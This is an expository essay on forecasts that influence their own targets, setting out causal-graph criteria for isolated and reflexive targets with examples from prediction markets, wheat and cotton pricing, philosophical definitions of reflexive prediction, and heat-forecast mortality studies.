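# When a Forecast Can Change What It Forecasts: Causal-Graph Criteria for Isolated and Reflexive Targets

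## Forecasts, targets and causal graphs

Most methods for making and scoring forecasts assume that a forecast has no effect on what it predicts. This assumption often fails when forecasts concern people. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and traffic there increases. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome, and he thought this invalidated economic forecasts altogether. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "performativity" for a prediction's causal influence on what it predicts, and writers on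 finance also speak of "reflexivity".

A causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, makes it possible to ask exactly whether a forecast can influence the outcome at all and, if so, how much. The graph includes both the forecast and the thing forecast as variables. The forecast (F) is the published statement about a future or unknown quantity. The target (Y) is the variable that the forecast is about and that people later check it against. The choice of Y matters because one occasion can have several possible targets, and the forecast may affect them differently.

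### One earnings call, three targets

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, held its third-quarter earnings call on October 30, 2025. Traders on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had bet $84,000 on which words would be said during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Each contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a published forecast of about 70 percent. Under the contract rules in Accrue's *What will Coinbase say during their next earnings call?*, a listed term counted if anyone on the call used it, whatever the context.

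According to Slashdot's longer extract of the Bloomberg report, several listed terms had still not come up after the last analyst's question. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, then said he had been "tracking the prediction market about what Coinbase will say". In the transcript in MarketBeat's *Coinbase Global Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), he added the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3 to make sure they were said before the end of the call. Fortune (2025) covered the discussion that followed.

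Besides the words on that call, a person could have tried to forecast Coinbase's revenue, earnings per share or share price. Revenue for the quarter that ended on September 30 was $1.87 billion, against a consensus estimate of $1.8 billion (CUNY, 2025). Struct, a site that records prediction-market trades, lists 234 traders and about $56,000 of volume in a market on whether earnings per share would exceed $1.18. The share price rose 8 percent the day after the call.

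Suppose that on October 29 an intruder had broken into the markets and replaced every published price with a number they chose. Revenue would have been the same, since the quarter had ended a month earlier. The words might well have been different, because Armstrong was watching the markets. The effect on the share price is less certain. The Block's *Polymarket brings prediction markets to company earnings after US clearance* reported that Polymarket has a partnership with Stocktwits, a social platform for share traders, which puts earnings odds next to discussion of the companies. So the odds can reach people who buy and sell shares, but whether anyone traded Coinbase stock because of them is unknown. The 8 percent rise is no evidence either way, because the company had just beaten its estimates, and that alone could have raised the price.

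### Seeing a forecast and setting one

In the theory of causal graphs, the intruder's action is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to 1921 work by the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. A directed path is a chain of arrows, each starting where the previous one ends. A common cause of two variables is a third variable with a directed path to each.

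To intervene on F is to set its value from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. This is written do(F = f). P(Y | do(F = f)) is the distribution of the target when somebody sets the forecast to f, whereas P(Y | F = f) is its distribution when the forecast happens to be f.

Observing a value and setting it can have very different implications. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality*, gives two premises about roofs: my neighbor's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and if I hose my roof it will get wet. Taken literally, they imply that hosing my roof wets my neighbor's. Pearl uses the puzzle to argue that causal language needs probabilities, but it also illustrates the difference between observing and setting. A wet roof is normally good evidence that the one next door is wet, because rain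 falls on both, but not when I have wet it with a hose. *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford's statistics department, expresses the same asymmetry in symbols for smoking and cancer. If smoking causes cancer and cancer does not cause smoking, then P(smokes | do(cancer)) = P(smokes), although observing a cancer diagnosis does make it more likely that the patient smoked.

Forecasts of Coinbase's results work like the wet roof. The main driver of the company's results is trading volume, especially by retail customers, and outsiders can follow trading on crypto exchanges day by day. Volume in July, August and September therefore influences both the revenue and the forecast of it. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let volume be high or low with equal probability. In a high-volume quarter the company beats its estimate 90 percent of the time, in a low-volume quarter 30 percent.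 Traders see the volume and publish the right number. Then

P(beat | F = 0.9) = 0.9 and P(beat | F = 0.3) = 0.3,

but

P(beat | do(F = 0.9)) = P(beat | do(F = 0.3)) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6.

Over a long record, the company beats its estimate 60 percentage points more often in quarters when the forecast is confident than in quarters when it is doubtful. But if the intruder posts the same number every quarter regardless of volume, the company beats its estimate 60 percent of the time, whether that number is 0.9 or 0.3. The whole association therefore comes from the common cause. A correlation between a forecast and its target is a sign of skill, not of influence. Any competent forecast should show one, because a forecaster's job is to find things that bear on the target and base the number on them.

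The same holds for forecasts of what someone will say, where it is easy to suspect that the forecast influences the speaker. In July 2026, regulators revealed that President Trump's longtime teleprompter operator had bet correctly on Kalshi on what the president would and would not say in public (NPR, *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy*, 2026). If those bets moved the odds, they made the odds more accurate. The natural explanation is that a prepared text shaped both the bets and the speech, which doesn't require an arrow from the odds to the president.

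The two explanations are hard to distinguish using records alone. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) draw a graph with three arrows: from a person's features X to a prediction, from the same features to the outcome, and from the prediction to the outcome. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, two people with the same features always receive the same prediction, so the records never show what happens when similar people receive different ones. In general, no amount of such data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. They prove that random variation in the predictions is one sufficient way to make the two effects separable.

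### The isolation criterion

A target is isolated from a forecast when the causal graph contains no directed path from F to Y. If a target is isolated, then

P(Y | do(F = f)) = P(Y) for every forecast f,

where f may also stand for publishing nothing at all.

In a causal model, each variable's value depends on its direct causes and a chance disturbance. An intervention on F cuts the arrows into F, sets F to the value f, and leaves the rule for every other variable unchanged. If no directed path runs from F to the target Y, then F is not a direct or indirect cause of Y. Everything that determines Y is therefore the same as it would have been without the intervention, so Y's distribution cannot depend on f. This holds even if F and Y have common causes, because the intervention only cuts the arrows from those causes into F.

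The converse is false, because P(Y | do(F)) can equal P(Y) for every forecast even when the target is not isolated. Suppose each ten-point increase in the published odds of "staking" makes a chief executive four points more likely to say the word as a joke, but also prompts the company's lawyer to send a warning that makes him four points less likely to say it. Two directed paths run from the forecast to the word, and their effects cancel. Effects can also cancel across people. If high odds lead half of all executives to say a word they would have left out, and the other half to leave out a word they would have said, the overall frequency may stay the same even though the forecast changes what every executive does.

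In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) also treat the forecast as a variable in a causal model, and they allow for this exception in a footnote. They class it as a violation of faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires them to be. They add that the exception disappears if the target's distribution must stay the same under every set of mechanisms the graph permits, because the graph itself must then separate the forecast from the target.

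A reflexive target is one whose probability distribution changes with the content of the forecast or with whether anyone publishes it. The word in the lawyer example is therefore neither isolated nor reflexive, but this status is precarious because the word becomes reflexive as soon as the lawyer is away. Where one can show that there is no path from the forecast to the target, it is better to rely on that, because it does not depend on the sizes of any effects.

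US regulators recently drew a distinction similar to the one between isolated and reflexive targets, but not identical to it. In September 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives exchanges, advised that contracts on whether a named person says certain words or attends an event are presumptively susceptible to manipulation. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, reports the contrast behind the advisory: no single person controls Federal Reserve rate decisions, election results or aggregate sports scores, but a podcast host does control their own catchphrase. Control by one person does make a path from forecast to target short and easy to exploit. But an election that nobody controls may still respond to forecasts, because voters read them. And if a host never hears of the market, directly or through anyone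 else, the odds cannot affect what the host says, even though the host fully controls it.

### Loops and dates

Armstrong's closing remark looks like a loop. The odds led him to say the words, and the words then settled the odds. Causal graphs of the standard kind do not permit loops, since no directed path may return to the variable it started from. The difficulty goes away when each variable carries a date. The odds a few minutes before the end of the call are one variable, the words he spoke are a later one, and the odds after he had spoken are later still:

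odds before the remark → words spoken → odds after the remark.

The apparent circle is a path through three dated variables, so anyone who asks whether "the forecast" influenced the target must specify the forecast's date. There was a causal path to the words from the odds before the remark, but not from the odds a minute later.

Dating the variables also shows that many targets are isolated. Causes precede their effects, so a forecast published today has no directed path to anything settled yesterday. Coinbase's third-quarter revenue was therefore isolated from any odds published in October, and we can know this without knowing how traders, accountants or executives behave. Being settled before the forecast is sufficient for isolation but not necessary, since next year's eclipses are still to come and no forecast will affect them.

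The revenue a company earned by September 30 is settled on that date, but the figure it announces on October 30 is a different variable, because accountants prepare it in between. Where they have discretion, a forecast published in those weeks could in principle affect the announced figure, though not the sales behind it. People may also act in advance on a forecast they expect. A manager who knows that analysts will publish estimates in October may push for sales in September. The cause is the manager's expectation in September, and the October forecast still has no causal path back to those sales. Replacing the forecast number at the last moment would not change them, though ending the practice of publishing estimates might change them considerably.

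### Forecasts that stay private

So far F has meant a published statement. Somebody has to compute a forecast before anyone can publish it, and the computed forecast, C, is a separate variable with its own arrows. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which in their account have no causal powers, from public predictions, which can alter the course of events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take this distinction as the starting point of the formal theory.

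For a forecaster who does nothing but forecast, it is the right distinction. For others it is too simple. A bank that estimates an applicant's creditworthiness need not tell the applicant, or anybody else, what the estimate is. The estimate determines the interest rate, though, and the interest rate changes the applicant's finances, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out. The path runs

computed forecast → owner's action → target,

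and publication does not appear in it. An investment fund that privately expects a share to rise, and buys a great many, is in the same position.

If the fund also publishes its forecast, the computed number C becomes a common cause of the published forecast F and the share price Y. C may then affect the price even if F does not. Suppose no other investor pays attention to the published forecast. Withholding it would not change the share price, so P(Y | do(F)) = P(Y), but a different computed number would have led to different purchases and a different price. The do-notation distinguishes intervening on F from intervening on C. For a forecast that is never published, the relevant causal path is the one that starts at C.

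The case of George Santos, a former congressman, is an extreme example. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission settled its first enforcement action over manipulation in a prediction market. It found that Santos had traded a contract on his own attendance at the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements meant to move its price. He was better placed than anyone to predict whether he would attend, and he could also bring about whichever outcome paid him. Classical theory excludes such forecasters by assumption. Boeken and colleagues quote McCarthy's 1956 work on paying for forecasts, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. The assumption has to cover what forecasters do as well as what they publish, because a forecaster like Santos can change the outcome through his own actions.

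### Chains, forks and colliders

Isolation concerns only directed paths. Determining which variables carry information about which others requires d-separation, a rule that considers every path through the graph, including paths that go against some of the arrows. It checks the middle variable of every three in a row on a path.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are dependent but become independent once B is known. For example, A could be the odds, B what Armstrong saw on his screen, and C the words he spoke. If the odds reached him only through the screen, someone who already knows what was on it learns nothing more about his words from the odds.

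A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way, but here A and C are dependent because B causes both. For example, trading volume affects both the published odds on Coinbase's results and the results themselves, so the two are dependent. Among quarters with identical volume, the invented forecast above no longer distinguishes good results from bad ones.

A collider, A → B ← C, reverses the pattern. The outer variables start out independent and become dependent once B is known. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with a thought experiment of Pearl's. A sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather, so knowing whether it is on doesn't help predict rain. Both the sprinkler and rain wet the grass. A person who finds the grass wet and the sprinkler off can conclude that it has probably rained. The same effect can arise with forecasts. Suppose newspapers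 write about a forecast only when it was bold or the outcome was dramatic. In a collection of press cuttings, every forecast with a dull outcome will have been bold, so boldness will seem to go with dull outcomes even if forecast and outcome are unrelated.

A set of known variables blocks a route between two variables if the route contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects is in the set. If every route is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given that set. Boeken and colleagues remove a forecast's influence by conditioning on the response to it, which blocks a chain at its middle variable.

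Isolation and d-separation are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. Coinbase's revenue is isolated from the October odds because no directed path connects them, but the two are not d-separated when nothing else is known, because the fork through trading volume is open. The odds are informative about revenue only because of this open fork. If a target were d-separated from the forecast when nothing else was known, the forecast would carry no information about it.

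### Outcome sensitivity

A directed path only shows that influence is possible. Some paths carry almost nothing, and it would be odd to put a stock price that moves by a fraction of a cent in the same class as a word that a chief executive reads off a betting site. Outcome sensitivity measures the difference: it is how much the target's distribution moves per unit change in the forecast, when the forecast changes by intervention. Suppose, for a word on some future call,

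P(word spoken | do(F = 0.20)) = 0.30
P(word spoken | do(F = 0.80)) = 0.60.

The forecast has risen by 0.60 and the probability by 0.30, so the sensitivity is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Every ten percentage points added to the published forecast add five to the actual probability. For the beaten estimate in the earlier example, both lines would have read 0.60, so the sensitivity is zero, as it must be for an isolated target. The sensitivity can also be negative, as when a higher predicted chance of a traffic jam keeps drivers away and lowers the actual chance.

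Sensitivity also affects whether a forecaster can be right. If the relationship in the two lines above is linear, the chance of the word is 0.20 + 0.5 × F. Publishing 0.20 then makes the true chance 0.30, and publishing 0.80 makes it 0.60. Publishing 0.40 makes it 0.40. This is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply the same idea to predictions about individuals. In their simplest model, the outcome is a function of a person's features plus α times the prediction. When α = 0, the prediction has no effect on the outcome, and the model reduces to ordinary supervised learning. Research on performative prediction more often uses epsilon-sensitivity, an upper bound on how far an entire data distribution moves when a model's parameters change.

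A single slope can miss part of a forecast's influence, as in the Coinbase call. Nothing in Armstrong's remark suggests that he cared whether "staking" was trading at 20 cents or at 80; he read from a list of words. If so, the level of the odds had almost no effect on what he said, but the existence of a market may have raised the probability of his saying a word he would otherwise have left out from near zero to near one. A comparison of P(Y | do(F = f)) across forecasts should therefore include the case in which nobody publishes a forecast.

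## A wheat price forecast: is reflexivity a property of the domain?

Philosophers of science have discussed forecasts that affect their own accuracy since the 1950s, and their usual example is wheat. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the version that the philosopher Roger Buck published in 1963. An agricultural economist expects an oversupply of wheat and forecasts a sharp fall in the price. The growers hear of the forecast, believe it and switch so much land to other uses that the oversupply never arrives. The price may even rise a little. The path is

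published forecast → growers' expectations → area sown → harvest → price after the harvest.

Suppose wheat sold for $6 a bushel last year. If nobody publishes a forecast, growers expect $6 again and sow so much that the price falls to $4. The economist calculates this and publishes $4. Growers now expect $4, sow less, and the price comes out at $6. The private calculation was correct, but publishing it made it wrong by $2. If the price is always $10 minus the forecast, each dollar added to the forecast lowers the price by a dollar, so the outcome sensitivity is −1, and a forecast of $5 would have come true. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists under certain conditions, and in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) they complained that Buck had misunderstood their theorem.

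### Other targets in the same market

An economist could forecast other things about wheat besides its price after the harvest. Growers sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer, so it also matters whether the forecast appears in August or in December.

| Target | Forecast published in August | Forecast published in December |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's harvest | Isolated | Isolated |
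| Rainfall next spring | Isolated | Isolated |
| Area sown this autumn | Path through growers' plans | Isolated |
| Price after next summer's harvest | Path through the area sown | Path through storage, fertilizer and abandoned fields |
| Area sown next autumn | Path through growers' plans | Path through growers' plans |

Rainfall is isolated even though it is in the future and helps determine the price. The arrow runs from rain to harvest, and growers' responses to a price forecast don't affect rainfall. Yield per acre is less clear-cut. It depends heavily on the weather, but growers who expect a low price may spend less on fertilizer, which reduces the yield. They may also take their worst fields out of wheat first, which raises the average yield.

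In September 1927 the US Department of Agriculture forecast that cotton prices would drop over the next few months, and they did. According to Townsend's *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*, Congress believed that the forecast had caused the drop. In January 1928 a House committee held hearings on a bill to prohibit officials from predicting the prices of cotton, wheat and other crops. The Agricultural Marketing Act of 1929 then prohibited predictions of cotton prices in government reports.

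The drop was weak evidence for what Congress believed, because a competent forecaster with no influence would also have been right. If the forecast did influence the price, it cannot have done so by making growers switch crops, as in Buck's example, because American growers plant cotton in spring and the area sown was settled by September. It could have led merchants to put off buying and owners to hurry to sell, and both reactions push the price towards the forecast. Growers who switch crops push the price away from it. A forecast of low prices for the same crop in the same country can therefore help make itself false if it is published before planting, and true if it is published at harvest.

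### The view that the domain decides

Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1928 book rejected economic forecasting as a whole, illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride the train all the way to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) argued that a prediction can become part of the situation it describes, and that this is "peculiar to human affairs". His example was an imaginary bank that is flourishing in 1932 until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on anyone's prediction of its return. In a footnote he named the opposite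 of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that it fails to come true, as Buck's wheat forecast does.

Merton was right about the comet and the bank, but they differ in more than their domain. The rumor could affect the bank's solvency on Thursday but not the amount of cash in the vault on the evening before the rumor began, although both are human affairs. Some predictions about nature also affect their targets. Harel describes a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who believes the prediction invents a technology that can, and the asteroid misses. The physics is the same as for Halley's comet, but in this case somebody was able to act on the object after hearing the forecast.

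Harel's real example is the snow leopard. From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, many scientists thought the species would probably soon die out. Governments and other organizations responded with conservation programs, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the snow leopard off its list of endangered species. Harel considers this a clear case of a self-defeating prediction. It shows a possible path from a zoological forecast to an animal population, but it is harder to tell how much the forecast contributed, because falling numbers could have prompted both the forecast and the conservation work. To attribute the recovery to the forecast, one would need to know what conservationists would have done given the same counts but no prediction of extinction.

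Some statements of the domain view come close to a causal criterion. *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, by the economist Ludwig von Mises, contrasts the course of nature, which expectations cannot influence, with the sphere in which human action can operate. A deflectable asteroid falls inside that sphere, and so does last year's harvest, unless the sphere covers only what people can still change. An archived web article, *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, quotes Merton's sentence about nature with the added words "untouched by human hands", which are not in the 1948 text. With that qualification the asteroid is no longer a counterexample, but the claim is now about which targets people can affect, so it no longer classifies the whole of astronomy or economics.

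### Grünbaum's missile

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked Merton's claim in 1956 with an example that has no human on the path from forecast to outcome. A computer tracks a homing missile and predicts that it will miss its target on its present course. The computer sends the missile this information as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the case of the government economist whose forecast of an oversupply leads wheat growers to change their plans.

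Buck replied in 1963 that a reflexive prediction needs a belief, and that the growers act on one whereas the missile obeys orders. Grünbaum answered that he had been criticizing Merton's account, not Buck's, and in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) he accepted much of Buck's analysis as it applied to the social sciences. Buck closed the exchange by calling it "a polite exercise of talking past each other", and Harel agrees with that description. Vetterling had already observed in *More on Reflexive Predictions* (1976) that Buck's definition settles the question in advance because it mentions social actors.

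On the causal criterion Grünbaum has the better of it, since a directed path can pass through a steering fin as well as through a mind. But Buck had noticed a real difference between the two cases. The growers respond to a published statement. The missile responds to instructions that the computer derives from its own calculation:

computed forecast → instructions → course → hit or miss.

If the computer also displayed "will miss" on a screen, an intruder could change the display to "will hit" and the missile would still correct its course. The example therefore shows a computed forecast, rather than a published one, influencing the outcome, as a bank's private credit estimate does. It refutes Merton if his claim covers every prediction that affects its own outcome, but not if it covers only predictions that work by being heard and believed.

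Harel takes belief to be essential to reactivity, his word for the phenomenon. On his view, reactivity can occur outside the social sciences, as the asteroid and the snow leopard show, but only in cases that involve agents, because only agents react to their beliefs. Harel thinks human beings are the only such agents known, though animals, robots, advanced AI systems or rational aliens could in principle be others. The causal criterion depends on the arrows in the causal graph, so we can apply it without deciding who counts as an agent.

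### Definitions from Buck to Kopec

Buck and his successors applied the word "reflexive" to a prediction, not to its target, and defined it by the prediction's truth. Buck set four conditions. First, the prediction's truth value would have been different if its dissemination status, public or private, had been different. Second, that status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold beliefs that affected what happened. Third, those people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the forecaster or by whoever calls the prediction reflexive.

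In a causal graph, the belief requirement means that the path from forecast to target must pass through somebody's belief in the forecast. This excludes the missile and probably the Coinbase call, since Brian Armstrong did not have to believe the odds to read out the words. The requirement that something be unexpected has no counterpart in a graph. If an economist publishes a forecast every August and everyone comes to expect the growers' reaction, the forecast may stop being reflexive by Buck's definition even though the graph has not changed.

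Buck's definition requires the forecast to change its own truth value, which leaves out more ordinary cases. Suppose the economist forecasts only that wheat will end below $5. A few growers cut back in response, and the price ends at $4.80 instead of $4. The forecast is true either way, so the definition does not cover it, even though it raised the price by a fifth.

There is a reason why these definitions compare publication with privacy and leave the content of the forecast alone. Whether a forecast is true depends both on what it states and on what happens, so truth is a collider:

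forecast → truth ← target.

If an astronomer moves a correct prediction of a comet's return by a year, the prediction becomes false but the comet is unaffected. Anyone who tests a forecast's influence by checking whether its truth changes must therefore keep its content fixed and vary only whether, or how, people hear it. The content can vary freely if the test tracks changes in the target itself.

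In 1973, Romanos removed the references to belief and social actors. He called a prediction reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" is a causal factor in whether it comes out true or false. A rain forecast printed in English in *The New York Times* differs in style from the same forecast in another language or paper. A prediction is self-fulfilling if its style turns it from false to true, and self-frustrating if its style turns it from true to false. In graph terms, Romanos requires a directed path from the manner of publication to the forecast's truth, through any variables. Vetterling thought this the most acceptable account but kept only the dissemination, which leaves out the effect wording can have by itself. Growers might react more to "glut" than to "a price of $4", for example. The $4.80 case still falls outside both versions.

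Kopec closed that gap in 2011 by separating a strong from a weak sense. A prediction is strongly reflexive if disseminating it changes its truth value, and weakly reflexive if disseminating it changes the probability of the predicted event. In an invented election, one candidate leads by nine votes and the ten remaining voters will decide by tossing coins. The leader loses only if all ten vote for the rival, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Without a forecast, the leader's chance of winning is therefore 1,023/1,024, about 99.9 percent.

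Now suppose somebody publishes a forecast that the leader will win. If this persuades all ten to vote for the leader, the leader's chance rises to 1. The forecast is weakly reflexive, but it raises the leader's chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point and would almost certainly have been true anyway. If sympathy for the underdog instead makes each of the ten vote for the rival with probability 0.9, the rival gets all ten votes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and the leader's chance falls to about 65 percent. The strong sense is hard to apply here. If the leader then loses, it requires knowing whether the leader would have won without the forecast, which depends on the results of ten coin tosses that never happened. The weak sense requires only the leader's chances with and without the forecast, and the difference between them can be large or small.

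In graph terms, Kopec's weak sense compares the probability of the predicted event under do(publish f) with its probability under do(publish nothing). It is the closest of these definitions to outcome sensitivity, but a forecast can leave that probability unchanged and still affect the rest of the distribution. For example, publishing a forecast that wheat will end below $5 might leave the probability of that event at 80 percent but raise the price in the other 20 percent of cases from $6 to $9.

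*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) had come nearer to the isolation criterion before Romanos wrote. Rochberg called a public prediction self-affecting if a plausible causal chain leads from the people who know of it to the events predicted. He included predictions that might affect themselves but do not, so a possible path was enough. He also drew a flow chart whose arrows lead from the source of a prediction through a group's beliefs and plans to its actions. But he excluded influences too small to matter, such as a change of one or two votes in a national election, so his yes-or-no definition combines whether a path exists with how strong its effect is. The same change could decide the election with ten coin-tossers.

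Harel wants a definition that scientists can test without asking what would have happened otherwise, so he compares a theory's predictions at two times. An economist's theory predicts wheat prices correctly while it is private. Growers then learn of it, believe it and change what they sow, and its next prediction fails. The earlier successes matter because if the theory had already been failing, the growers' reaction would not be needed to explain the new failure. But a drought or a new tariff between the two seasons could also make a good theory fail. Harel rules this out by requiring that the growers' belief explain their reaction and that the reaction be sufficient to make the prediction false. These are causal claims, and a record of correct and incorrect predictions cannot establish them.

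Belief is a problem for Harel's definition too. In another of his examples, a ministry economist controls the price of wheat and forecasts how much growers will produce. The growers produce less, at some cost to themselves, so that the shortage will discredit the economist and lead the minister to raise the price. The definition requires the growers to believe the forecast, but they are acting to make it false. At most, they believe it would come true if they did nothing. There is a directed path from the forecast to the quantity produced whether or not they believe the forecast.

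### Silence and other forecasts

Harel's main objection to Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec is that publication can make a prediction true without anyone reacting to its content. He imagines a scholar whose prediction of the number of papers that will appear in a group of open journals is one too high. The scholar publishes the prediction in one of those journals, which adds one paper to the count and makes the prediction correct. By all three writers' definitions, the prediction is reflexive even if nobody reads it.

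Adding numbers to the example separates the effect of publishing a forecast from the effect of its content. The scholar's paper raises the count from 499 to 500, and the count would still have been 500 if the scholar had predicted 300 or 700. Harel leaves such cases out because he is interested in reactions to content. A target is reflexive if it responds to either the publication of a forecast or its content.

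The wheat prices show the reverse. Without a forecast, growers expect last year's $6 and the price falls to $4. If the economist publishes $6, growers' expectations don't change, and the price is again $4. Publishing $6 therefore has no effect compared with publishing no forecast. But publishing $4 would have brought the price to $6, so the choice between these two forecasts changes the price by $2.

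The two comparisons are

P(Y | do(F = f)) against P(Y | do(F = nothing)), and
P(Y | do(F = f)) against P(Y | do(F = g)),

where f and g are two possible forecasts. If every forecast leaves the target exactly as silence would, no two forecasts can differ in their effects. It does not follow from a single harmless forecast that the others are harmless, nor from equal effects among all the forecasts that publishing has no effect.

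Someone choosing which forecast to publish needs to compare the effects of different forecasts. Congress was deciding whether the Department of Agriculture should publish any forecast, so it needed to compare the effects of publishing one with those of publishing none. That comparison depends on what people do without an official forecast. Growers, for example, may rely on last year's price or on a broker who has cotton to sell.

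## Weather forecasts: the temperature, the deaths and the harvest

Weather is the usual example of something that forecasts cannot change. Forecasters could announce any temperature for tomorrow afternoon, and the air would be about as warm as it would have been anyway. But people consult forecasts to decide whether to work outdoors, visit an elderly neighbor or sow a field, and those decisions affect how many people die in a heat wave and how much a farm produces. Deaths and harvests are also targets that somebody could forecast. For a hot day the graph is

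temperature forecast → people's plans → exposure to heat → deaths ← temperature.

Hot weather raises both the forecast temperature and the number of deaths, so a study of the forecast's effect on deaths has to compare days with the same actual temperature but different forecasts.

### Heat forecasts and deaths

In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) matched all deaths in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's day-ahead temperature forecast for each county. Their data cover 13.6 million county-days. Because some forecasts were wrong, they could in effect compare days in the same county and season that were equally warm but had different forecasts.

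If forecast errors are as good as random, they have roughly the same effect as an intruder altering the published number. The argument for this assumption is that forecasters already use what they know, so they can't predict their own errors. The assumption would fail if something left out of the analysis, such as humidity, both misled forecasters and killed people. Adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the analysis barely changed the results.

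On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too low added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about three deaths in a county of four million. Each degree by which it was too high had an estimated effect of 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Below freezing, forecasts that were too high added 0.013 deaths per degree. The outcome sensitivity of deaths therefore depends on the season and on whether the forecast is too high or too low.

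Shrader and colleagues also found changes in behavior that could explain the deaths. On hot days, a forecast one degree higher, at the same actual temperature, reduced people's leisure by 40 minutes and increased their housework and other work at home by 28 minutes. It also raised residential electricity demand by 0.14 percent, so the demand that a power company tries to forecast itself responds to the weather forecast.

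### The content of a forecast and its accuracy

These results concern the content of a forecast, or what happens when the published number changes and the weather does not. In the same study's headline result, which concerns accuracy, Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical size of forecast errors would save 2,200 lives a year. That figure compares two forecasting systems over many days, and such a comparison can show no difference in deaths even when every forecast affects how many people die.

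Let e be the forecast minus the actual temperature, and suppose that errors average zero. If a higher forecast always makes people more careful, deaths on a hot day might be

deaths = a − b × e.

A forecast that is one degree too high then saves b lives, and one that is a degree too low costs b lives. Over many days the errors cancel and average deaths equal a, however large the errors are. Greater accuracy saves nobody, although changing any one forecast would change the number of deaths. If errors in both directions do harm, deaths might instead be

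deaths = a + c × e².

Average deaths are now a plus c times the variance of the errors, so more accurate forecasts save lives. This depends on the curve being convex, meaning that errors on one side do more harm than errors on the other do good. The hot-day estimates fit this condition, because forecasts that were too low increased deaths and forecasts that were too high did not reduce them. However, the convexity on hot days was no longer statistically significant when the researchers fitted a quadratic curve instead of two straight lines.

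Evidence that accuracy saves lives therefore implies that deaths respond to forecasts, but finding no effect of accuracy would not imply that deaths are isolated. According to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader, Stephan Thies and other researchers asked professional forecasters how much US temperature forecasts could improve. They estimate that improvements of that size would reduce annual heat deaths by 18 percent by 2100, or by about 25 percent if progress is faster. The main estimates assume that people continue to respond to forecasts as they do now, but a record of accuracy can increase the outcome sensitivity. Thies points out that people may come to rely more on very accurate forecasts, which could save more lives but could also make a rare error more dangerous.

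Heat alerts allow another comparison, between issuing a warning and not issuing one. The Weather Service issues an alert when it expects the heat index to pass a threshold. *Evaluations of heat action plans for reducing the health impacts* explains that Weinberger and colleagues used mistaken forecasts near the threshold to find equally hot days with and without alerts in 20 US cities. According to *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, they found no overall reduction in deaths on alert days, though there was a reduction in Philadelphia. A second study by the same group, of people aged 65 and over, also found no reduction in deaths, but more hospital admissions for heat stroke and dehydration-related disorders. Alerts may have prompted people to seek care, or the alert days may have been more dangerous in ways the matching missed.

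The lack of an effect on deaths is compatible with the results of Shrader and colleagues, whose estimate of the effect of temperature forecasts hardly changed when they accounted for alerts. People without an alert could still read in the forecast that the next day would be very hot, so an alert may add little.

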